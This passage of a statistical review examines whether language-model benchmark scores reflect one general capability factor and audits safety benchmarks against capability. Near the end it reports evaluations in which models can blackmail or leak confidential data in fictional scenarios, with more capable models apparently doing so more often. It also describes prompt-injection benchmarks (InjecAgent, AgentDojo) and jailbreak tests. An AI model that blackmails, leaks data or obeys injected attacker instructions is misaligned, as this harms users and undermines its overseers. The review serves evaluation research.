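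In ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors explained. In the structured model, three factors together accounted for most of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be "illusory".

However, Kearns also ran a version that transformed the scores but left out size:

| Version | Shares of the largest factors | Variance in each factor explained by size | RMSEA |
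|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% | 0.068 |

The factor split up just as much without size, so including size cannot have caused the split. Including size also barely changed the factors' relationship with size. The two largest factors apparently swapped places, since their shares are almost equal. One factor in the structured model has a relationship of 55% with size, compared with 47% for the supposedly illusory general factor. If 47% makes the general factor a stand-in for size, the same reasoning should apply to the factor with 55%.

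The transformation also improved the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Adding model size made it slightly worse for both the transformed and the original scores, raising it from 0.088 to 0.089 for the original ones.

Including size did improve the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. For transformed scores, the criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This is good evidence that a language model's size helps to predict its benchmark scores. The scores could still have a general factor, because one that depended partly on size would lead to the same improvement.

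### How rotation can split a factor

Rotation may explain part of the change from one dominant factor to several. Kearns calculated each factor's share from its squared loadings, and those depend on the rotation. For example, take four tests and two uncorrelated factors:

| Test | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
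| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Share of explained variance | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |

There seems to be one dominant factor before rotation, but there are two equal factors afterwards. Both solutions imply exactly the same correlations, 0.73 between A and B and 0.55 between A and C, so both fit the data equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the shares alone whether a general factor exists.

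The transformation changed the correlations themselves, so rotation may not be the whole explanation. Comparing the first eigenvalues of the original and transformed scores would separate the two effects, because these eigenvalues do not depend on rotation.

The factors also look a little like levels of difficulty. The first rises earliest with size and has its highest loadings on simple tasks, such as counting objects and reading dates. The second rises later and covers sarcasm and causal judgement. The third appears mainly in the largest models, on tasks that require tracking changes over many steps. Kearns interprets the three factors as different capabilities, but easy, medium and hard tests of a single ability could produce a similar pattern, as may have happened in the HELM data.

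### Predicting a missing subtask

Kearns also tested whether the structured model's factors predict new results better than principal components do. For each subtask, Kearns estimated every language model's factors or components from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a prediction formula to the language models in the bottom 80% on that subtask and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

The mean squared error, measured on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for PCA. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. One subtask, in which language models work out from a schedule when someone was free, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two errors. Without it, the errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

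Kearns reports that the difference in error between PCA and the structured model is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same subtasks. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask is fairer, but with the published errors the difference is still not significant (p is about 0.18). The comparison also used the original scores for PCA and transformed scores for the structured model, so any real advantage might come from the transformation.

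Parameter count alone predicted the missing subtasks much less accurately than either method did, so PC1 and the other components must contain substantial information besides parameter count. This is evidence against the common factor being only a stand-in for model size, although it might still reflect training compute.

### Equal preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that one model family may seem better than another because it has trained more on the test task. This training includes practice on similar questions as well as leaked ones. They propose fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before testing them.

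*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, which made 1,464 copies. They tried three learning rates for each copy and used separate validation questions to choose the best result.

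Before fine-tuning, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average correlation was 0.76, meaning they agreed on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, the average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

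The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Among the Qwen models it rose from 74% to 93%, so a single number described almost all the differences between them.

With equal preparation, the general factor became stronger and the smaller components shrank. If the factor had come mainly from some developers preparing their models for every test, equal preparation should have weakened it. This suggests that unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks rather than their agreement. Some of what looks like a separate mathematical or factual ability may therefore be familiarity with a type of question.

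Fine-tuning might have created some of the agreement, because every result also depends on how well a model learns from examples. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning correlated at 0.78 with benchmark results after fine-tuning, so the original models' perplexity largely predicted the later rankings. For instruction-tuned models the correlation was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

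Zhang and colleagues dropped one benchmark because its rankings ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they blamed on an unusual prompt. Dropping it may have made the agreement look a little stronger, but it would tend to do so both before and after fine-tuning, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no training data. This also made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more alike.

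### Compute after equal preparation

The stronger factor seems to depend heavily on scale. Zhang and colleagues found that PC1 scores after fine-tuning rose with pretraining compute. When they compared only models of similar size, the benchmarks agreed much less:

| Parameters (billions) | Kendall correlation before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
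| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Even in the smallest size group, models differ greatly in scale, from 70 million to 774 million parameters. In the group from 7 to 8 billion, where sizes are much closer, the benchmarks ranked only 64% of pairs of models in the same order after fine-tuning. Some of this drop is to be expected in any sample with a narrow range.

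The Pythia and Yi model families both had an average correlation of 0.25 before fine-tuning. Afterward, the correlation rose to 0.88 for Pythia, whose largest model took 171 times as much compute as its smallest, but only to 0.30 for Yi, whose models differ in compute by less than a factor of two. Equal preparation through fine-tuning thus produced a consistent ranking only in the family where compute varied widely.

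Compute may still not be the only cause. PC1 accounted for 67% of the variance among the seven Yi models after fine-tuning. By the formula given earlier, 24 unrelated benchmarks and seven models would produce a share of about 34% by chance. Something other than a large difference in compute probably made some Yi models better at many of the tasks, but seven models are too few to identify it.

### Comparing models built on the same base

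Another way to hold scale constant is to compare models fine-tuned from the same base model. These models share their size, their pretraining text and any benchmark questions that leaked into it. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used the same leaderboard as Kearns, but analyzed its six main benchmarks instead of the subtasks of a single benchmark. They identified the base models of 3,360 of the 4,576 models.

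Across the whole leaderboard, the first three principal components accounted for 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance. The team repeated the PCA for each of the eight most common base models. Five gave nearly the same three-dimensional pattern, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave clearly different patterns. A single PCA of the whole leaderboard can therefore hide differences between base models in how the scores vary.

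To look for causes, Jin and colleagues first applied independent component analysis to each group of models that shared a base model. This method estimates sources of variation that are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. They then searched for one set of three factors that would fit every group, ordered so that earlier factors could affect later ones but not the reverse. The strength of these effects could differ between base models.

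The arrangement fitted four base models well: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The first factor closely follows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second follows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, and the third follows scores on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that general capability affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics.

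They partly tested this by fine-tuning four models on the instructions in IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points, but BIG-Bench Hard scores changed by at most 3. Mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points in the two Qwen models and did not rise in Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B. The experiment gives only weak evidence that instruction following affects mathematics scores, but it shows that training exposure can greatly raise scores on one benchmark while leaving scores on a more general one almost unchanged.

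General capability, the first factor, was harder to change. Fine-tuning models on BIG-Bench Hard itself improved their scores only marginally. Across models, a curve based on pretraining compute explained 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores. Jin and colleagues conclude that compute largely determines general capability, while instruction following responds more to later training.

This supports Kearns's view that scale matters a great deal, but not that the general factor disappears after controlling for scale. The first factor also describes differences between models built on the same base, which have the same parameter count and pretraining compute. In those models, though, it may reflect something else, such as damage from poor fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four base models, and their formulas fit some others poorly. Their method is also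 designed to find a hierarchy, so a good fit shows that a hierarchy can describe the scores, not that the abilities must affect one another in that order.

### Scale as the yardstick

If the capabilities score mostly tracks scale, a high correlation between that score and a safety benchmark supports only the narrower claim that models trained with more compute tend to do better on the benchmark. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, the capabilities score correlated at 0.965 with compute and at 0.70 with TruthfulQA. If both figures are rank correlations for the same models, TruthfulQA's correlation with compute must be between 0.49 and 0.86.

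The narrower claim is enough to raise a suspicion of safetywashing, whether compute acts through one general ability or several. But it does not cover every gain in capability. Extra training in mathematics alone will raise a model's capabilities score, but a correlation that comes from scale gives little reason to expect the model's TruthfulQA score to rise too. Testing this would require comparing models that differ in capability but took similar compute to train. The 2024 base models offer almost no such variation, because compute and the capabilities score have a correlation of 0.965. That leaves only 7% of the variance in the score unexplained by compute, and some of that is noise.

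Fine-tuning the models equally before testing would make the capability side of such a comparison more reliable, but it would not suit many safety benchmarks. Practice on school mathematics problems helps to show how good at mathematics a model can become, but training a model to refuse harmful requests would change the tendency that a refusal test is supposed to measure.

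## Whether one factor still describes the newest models

Most of the factor analyses described so far used models from before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and other developers began to follow with their own reasoning models. Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest shortly before this and has weakened since, because developers started to build models with different strengths. If that is right, a capabilities score describes today's models less well than it described those of 2023.

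### A share that rose and then fell

The 39 models in Krakauer's paper date from February 2019 to December 2025, and their scores come mainly from developers' technical reports. The paper counts 246 scores, which would fill 45% of the table, but it reports that 42% is filled.

PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). To look for change over time, Krakauer left out GPQA Diamond, which raised the number of models with complete scores to 22, and divided these models into four periods. The last column is a correction explained below.

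| Period | Models | Mean correlation | PC1's share | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer attributes the peak to how developers worked at the time. Until early 2024 they all used much the same method, training larger models on more text, so every ability improved together. After that, some concentrated on code and others on long chains of reasoning, and many models began to rely on outside tools. On this reading, a general factor still exists, but models are becoming more specialised, and a second factor is starting to separate difficult reasoning from recall.

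### Four models in the last period

The eigenvalues for four benchmarks should add up to 4. In the last period, PC1's eigenvalue would then be 2.56 (64% of 4), leaving 1.44 for the other three. But the published second eigenvalue is 1.88. The published figures fit a total of 4n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This total would result from dividing by n when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when correlating them.

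The mistake hardly matters with a thousand models, but with four it inflates every eigenvalue by a third. The usual minimum eigenvalue of 1 for a factor is therefore too lenient. On the published scale, the minimum should be 1.33 for four models and 1.5 for three. Krakauer reports that the second eigenvalue passes the minimum in both the first and the last period. After rescaling, it passes only in the last period.

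Even the rescaled 1.41 is weak evidence of a second factor. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so one of the four eigenvalues is always zero and the other three average 1.33. Four unrelated benchmarks could easily produce a second eigenvalue of 1.41. They would also give PC1 at least half of the variance on average, because chance correlations are large in tiny samples. A share of 64% is therefore little evidence for or against a general factor. The mean correlation is just as uncertain. A single correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98.

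In an appendix, Krakauer ran a stricter test, a form of parallel analysis that shuffles each column of the real table 10,000 times. The first eigenvalue exceeded the threshold set by the shuffled tables in all seven analyses, and the second did so in none. For example, the second eigenvalue for the eight models of the second period was 0.24, and the threshold was 1.48. The last period has too few models for the test, so Krakauer calls the two-factor pattern there descriptive. The seven analyses don't rule out a second factor either, because the first is so dominant.

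### How correlations can fall while abilities stay the same

The drop from 92% to 80% between the second and third periods is based on more models. Krakauer repeated the comparison with GPQA Diamond included and found a similar drop, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the drop to real differences in how developers built their models, arguing that each period is too short for general progress to affect the result.

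But the second period lasts 13 months and the third about six. The second also contains GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which is the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores. A shorter period will usually contain models of more similar ability, and a narrower range lowers correlations. The formula for restricted samples given earlier implies that a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.73 if the spread of scores halves, and to 0.43 if the spread shrinks to slightly under a quarter. Those are the mean correlations for the last three periods, so a narrowing range could account for the whole decline. Comparing the standard deviations of the scores in each period would show how much of the decline the narrowing explains.

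Saturation also narrows the range of scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and o1 91.8% in late 2024. By 2024, four strong models were within 4 points of one another. When real differences are this small, chance errors make up more of the remaining variance.

Suppose two benchmarks would correlate at 0.90 if there were no chance errors. If differences in ability give the models' scores on each benchmark a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the observed correlation is 0.87. A few years later, the models being compared are all near the top, and differences in ability give their scores a standard deviation of only 2 points. With chance errors the same size, the observed correlation falls to 0.45, although the two abilities are as closely related as before. An error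 of 2 points is realistic because HumanEval has 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves 92% of them has a standard error of about 2 points.

Researchers can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, but then the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Krakauer calls this the problem of a "moving battery". It recurs because the harder benchmarks become saturated too. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that leading models had reached 96% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified by July 2026, less than two years after it became a common measure of programming ability.

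The effect of range also appears in another of Krakauer's analyses, which starts with the oldest models, adds the others in order of release and recalculates PC1 each time. PC1's share of the variance in the four benchmarks stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. So PC1's share is 93% when the newest models are analysed together with the older ones, but 64% when they are analysed alone.

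The 93% is inflated because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer removed this trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing the differences from the line. On the five benchmarks, PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore strengthens the general factor but isn't its only source.

### Signs of specialisation

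Krakauer also finds evidence for specialisation in the residuals left after subtracting PC1 from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between these residuals are negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general factor, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

However, the mean had to be close to −0.24. Subtracting PC1 leaves remainders whose weighted sum is zero for every model. Because the five weights are almost equal, a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative remainder on at least one other. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their mean correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. This would be true even if developers never had to sacrifice one ability for another.

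The correlations that stay positive after the subtraction are more informative: 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Krakauer interprets the first pair as measuring reasoning and the second as measuring the ability to carry out procedures. But MATH and GPQA Diamond are also the harder pair, so the split may reflect difficulty, as it may have in the HELM data.

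Krakauer also reports a "Great Rotation" in what makes up general ability. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample turned the direction of PC1 by 6.4 degrees, much further than adding most other models did. The rotation is still small, since two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Swapping one for the other would rarely change the order of two models unless they were already almost tied.

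Newer data provide better evidence of specialisation. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared scores on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, with scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models released by ten developers between 2024 and 2026. The two correlated at 0.72, but the line relating them was five times as steep for Google's models as for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's earlier models were relatively strong at reasoning, and its later ones were relatively strong at code. The slopes are rough because there are only about three models per developer, but the pattern resembles the "Claudiness" that Burnham found in Epoch AI's data. Developers can evidently give their models different strengths while the overall correlation stays high.

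### Three larger samples

Three other studies have far more data than four models per period. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses its own test results, published as a dataset called WILD.

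| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension | Mean correlation | Factors retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 0.79 | One |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | About 0.75 | One |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Almost 70% | At most 0.70 | Up to three |

The second mean correlation follows from the published loadings and the third from the formula for PC1's minimum share. All three correlations are well above the 0.43 in Krakauer's last period.

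WILD is the most complete of the three datasets. Every model answered all 109,564 questions under the same conditions, so there are no missing scores and no differences between developers' testing methods. But its models are from the generation of Claude 3 and GPT-4.1, along with many small open ones, and Krumdick and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost. WILD therefore cannot show whether the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived. In a small check on 16 tasks, the team did try their method for predicting scores on one later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that it worked about as well with reasoning switched on.

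The three factors in WILD may also partly reflect the choice of tasks. MMLU's subject exams account for 57 of the 163 tasks, and two collections of puzzles from the BIG-Bench family supply dozens more. Groups of similar tasks can produce their own factors.

Haznitrama and colleagues used newer and harder benchmarks than the 2024 studies did, including competition mathematics from 2025 and tasks in which the model operates a computer terminal. All ten loadings were still high, ranging from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The loading for Humanity's Last Exam may be lower partly because many models score close to zero on it, which compresses differences between weak models, as saturation does for strong ones.

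The factor analysis was a small part of their paper, and they report no checks on it, such as whether the result changes after removing near-copies or adjusting for release date. Seven of their ten benchmarks also appear in Zhu's table, in the same or a related version, and both studies use data from the same leaderboard, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

Zhu's data are the most relevant to Krakauer's claim because they come from July 2026 and include reasoning models. Artificial Analysis had tested many models several times with different reasoning settings, and Zhu counted each setting as a separate row. Of the leaderboard's 548 rows, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data would produce. This is good evidence that one dimension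 still accounts for most of the differences between models almost two years after reasoning models appeared.

A correlation across all the models in a sample is weaker evidence about the few at the top. If the leading models' scores vary a quarter as much as those of the whole sample, a correlation of 0.79 falls to about 0.31 within that group. A single score can then separate strong models from weak ones but predict poorly which of two leading models will do better at a particular task.

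### Economic benchmarks that pass one test and fail another

Zhu mainly asked whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that a general score does not. Four of the 12 benchmarks were of this kind. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete jobs through a computer's command line. The other two, from the τ-Bench family, test whether an agent can handle customer requests by following a company's rules.

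Zhu tested validity in two ways. The structural test removes the effect of release date from every score, then checks whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own. The predictive test hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other 11, first from their plain average and then from three factors. If the three factors predict better, the average must have left out something useful. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted, so that those scores could not influence the factors.

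Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before downloading the data, although the public deposit of the plan came later.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variance that the factors share | 74.5%: met |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | 50.5%: met |
| Removing the date trend weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points: not met |
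| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A retained factor on which all four load at 0.40 or more | Only one factor retained: not met |
| Three factors predict economic scores better than an average | Interval for the improvement excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods |

The third hypothesis narrowly missed its 15-point threshold, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one. The result also depends on what counts as a model. The plan specified one row per model, which leaves 89 rows and gives a fall of 24.1 points. Zhu instead used separate rows for each reasoning setting in the main analysis, calling this the more cautious choice, and reported the hypothesis as failed. The threshold itself was poorly justified, because Zhu chose it after mistaking the fall from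 72% to 41% in Kearns's study for the effect of correcting for scale.

On the economic benchmarks, the structural test showed no separate factor, but the predictive test showed useful information beyond the average. Three factors explained 81% of the variance in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for the average, and reduced mean squared error by 0.037 on the standardised scale (interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions improved clearly for three of the four benchmarks. For the fourth, τ²-Bench, the interval included zero.

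Zhu attributes the disagreement to how much evidence each test requires. To count as a factor, a group of benchmarks must share more variance than random data would. In this table, the eigenvalues total 12 and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other 11. A second factor would need almost two-thirds of that to reach the threshold of 1.57, but much less can measurably improve a prediction.

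The improvement does not show that paid work requires a special ability, because the three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, and the improvement there was slightly larger on average. With three factors, the formula can weight the remaining benchmarks differently for each hidden benchmark and rely more on those that resemble it. Terminal-Bench v2.1 closely resembles Terminal-Bench Hard, which is also in the table, and the two τ-Bench tests resemble each other. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stronger test.

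The result also depends on the prediction method. The three factors predicted better than the average with both linear methods, but the average did better, and by a wider margin, with both methods based on decision trees. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted more accurately, which is reasonable with only 96 rows. The extra factors are worth including in a linear forecast, but their number and meaning are uncertain. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first combined the economic benchmarks with other agent tasks, the second covered mostly academic questions and instruction following, and the third was mainly a test of research-level physics. After the date adjustment, the third correlated at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second.

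Krumdick and colleagues found something similar with older models. Given a model's answers to 16 questions, a method that measured one ability predicted the model's scores on unseen tasks about as well as a method that measured three. With answers to 128 questions, the three-ability method did better on every task.

### New tests borrowed from neuropsychology

Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, so a general factor among them might not extend to more basic mental abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with people into a collection called NeuroCognition. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model has to identify the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In a spatial working memory test, it has to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to match cards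 by a rule that changes without warning.

They gave the tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.50 to 0.97, but the result suggests that the general factor extends somewhat beyond the usual exams.

The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model built to work with images, got 49% of these puzzles right, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 40% and GPT-5 with 28%. People average 81%, and three of the ten models did no better than guessing among the eight options.

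Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that these puzzles measure a kind of abstract visual reasoning that standard benchmarks miss. They cite a correlation of 0.87 between scores on these puzzles and scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles. But only six models had scores on both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2, and the other five scored between 5% and 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about 0.65.

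By Burnham's reasoning, a correlation near zero on such an unusual test would count against a single underlying ability, but here the models may have had trouble seeing the puzzles. GPT-5 got 54% right on a multiple-choice version made of letters and symbols, compared with 43% for a small group of people. Its difficulty with the pictures therefore probably comes more from vision than from abstract reasoning.

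## Audits of safety benchmarks in 2026

In 2026, two groups revisited the subject of the 2024 safetywashing study with newer models. Wang and colleagues audited benchmarks for agents. Desai, Truong and colleagues audited 56 benchmarks on subjects from school mathematics to privacy in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Neither group used PC1 to measure capability.

### Four benchmarks for agents

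Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can rely on a single safety score. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as safe | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
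| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions | Ignoring the attacker | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives requests for harmful tasks with several steps | Completing little of the task | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office chat that contains an attacker's instructions | Ignoring the attacker | 5 |

Their capability measure is the average of a model's standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They ran both tests themselves, under the same conditions for every model. They also tried PCA on MMLU, GPQA and three of the safety benchmarks, with 18 models. The first component accounted for 49% of the variance, but parallel analysis of the ranked scores found no factor, and AgentHarm's weight changed sign when they left out Meta's models. They therefore drew no conclusions from the PCA.

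An average of two exams is easy to understand, but it measures little of a model's ability to plan or use tools. The 12-benchmark version of the safetywashing study had classified one of the two exams, GPQA, as a safety benchmark.

The safety benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but it ranked near the bottom on InjecAgent and was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, getting only 4% right. It was also one of the weakest models on GPQA. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good result there may be partly due to low ability. Wang and colleagues don't consider the disagreement a fault in the benchmarks, which test different behaviour. But a developer who replaced one score with another could choose a different model.

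### How the metric changes the correlation

R-Judge's official metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). A model that labels everything unsafe has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Its score is then

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

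R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1, 0.40 with recall and 0.16 with specificity (the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly), all calculated from the same answers. By the 2024 study's threshold of 0.40 for a low correlation, R-Judge would look like a capability benchmark under F1 and a distinct safety benchmark under specificity. The correlation with specificity was 0.85 among the first nine models the team tested, another sign that small samples give unreliable correlations.

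### Capability and three kinds of behaviour

Wang and colleagues then compared models' capability with their scores on three tests from outside the four benchmarks. τ²-bench measures success at customer service tasks. The misalignment test puts a model in fictional scenarios where it can blackmail someone or leak confidential information, and records 100 decisions. The jailbreak test uses 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, each presented in three ways meant to get past a model's refusals. For the misalignment and jailbreak tests, a higher score means a safer model.

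Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service, −0.44 with safety on the misalignment test and 0.08 with safety on the jailbreak test. More capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often on the misalignment test, but the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.85 to 0.09, so there may be no relationship. The difference between the customer service and misalignment correlations is more certain. On the 20 models with both scores, it was 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

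The jailbreak test originally presented its requests only through a role-playing prompt, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. This ceiling effect left all 11 tied for first place, so the test could not show which of them was safest. Because of the ties, the test's correlation with another benchmark could not exceed 0.94, even if the two rankings were perfectly consistent. When the test used all three ways of presenting the requests, no model had a perfect score.

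### Adding newer models

In July 2026 the team added newer models in two batches. They tried R-Judge on only the first batch and did not run the other agent benchmarks or τ²-bench on either. As a result, only the misalignment and jailbreak results cover the full set of models.

| Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original 21 | −0.45 | 0.08 |
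| All models | −0.16 (40 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |
| Change, with 95% interval | 0.27 (−0.25 to 0.78) | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.69) |

The −0.45 is the earlier −0.44, recalculated after the new models had changed the standardised MMLU and GPQA scores.

Both intervals for the change include zero, so the relationship between capability and safety may be the same in the two groups. Among the 19 new models, the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was 0.07. It was 0.54 in the first batch, of only six models, and 0.01 in the second, of 13. Wang and colleagues checked whether a different mix of developers explained the weaker correlation. They drew groups of 21 models with the original developer mix from the larger set and found a median correlation of −0.17, so the mix alone does not explain it. Newer models may behave differently, but these data cannot establish that.

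Before testing the second batch, the team predicted that the correlation for the combined group would be between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to 0.22, included −0.44. The prediction was also fairly easy, because the team had already seen the results for the original models and the first batch, which make up two-thirds of the combined group.

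### Adjusting for capability

If two safety benchmarks correlate, they may share a safety property, or capability may be raising both scores. Partial correlation separates these explanations by estimating how closely two benchmarks would agree among equally capable models. For benchmarks A and B and a capability measure C, it is

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Suppose two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them, which is most of the 0.6 and leaves 0.11. Capability also accounts for 49% of the variance in each benchmark, leaving 51%. Dividing 0.11 by 0.51 gives a partial correlation of 0.22.

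Wang and colleagues used ranks to measure the correlation between two tests after controlling for capability. They predicted each model's rank on both tests from its capability rank, subtracted the predicted ranks from the actual ranks, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences.

One large correlation remained, at 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test across 19 models. Adjusting for capability could remove little of it, because capability was almost unrelated to the jailbreak results. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure the same thing, but not that either measures safety in general. It also excludes two models that gave no usable AgentHarm result. When the team filled in every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, and in the least favourable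 case the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90.

The other partial correlations between the safety benchmarks and the three outside tests ranged from −0.23 to 0.37, and none was clearly different from zero. With about 18 models, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was at least about 0.62, so it could easily have missed moderate relationships.

### What adjustment can hide

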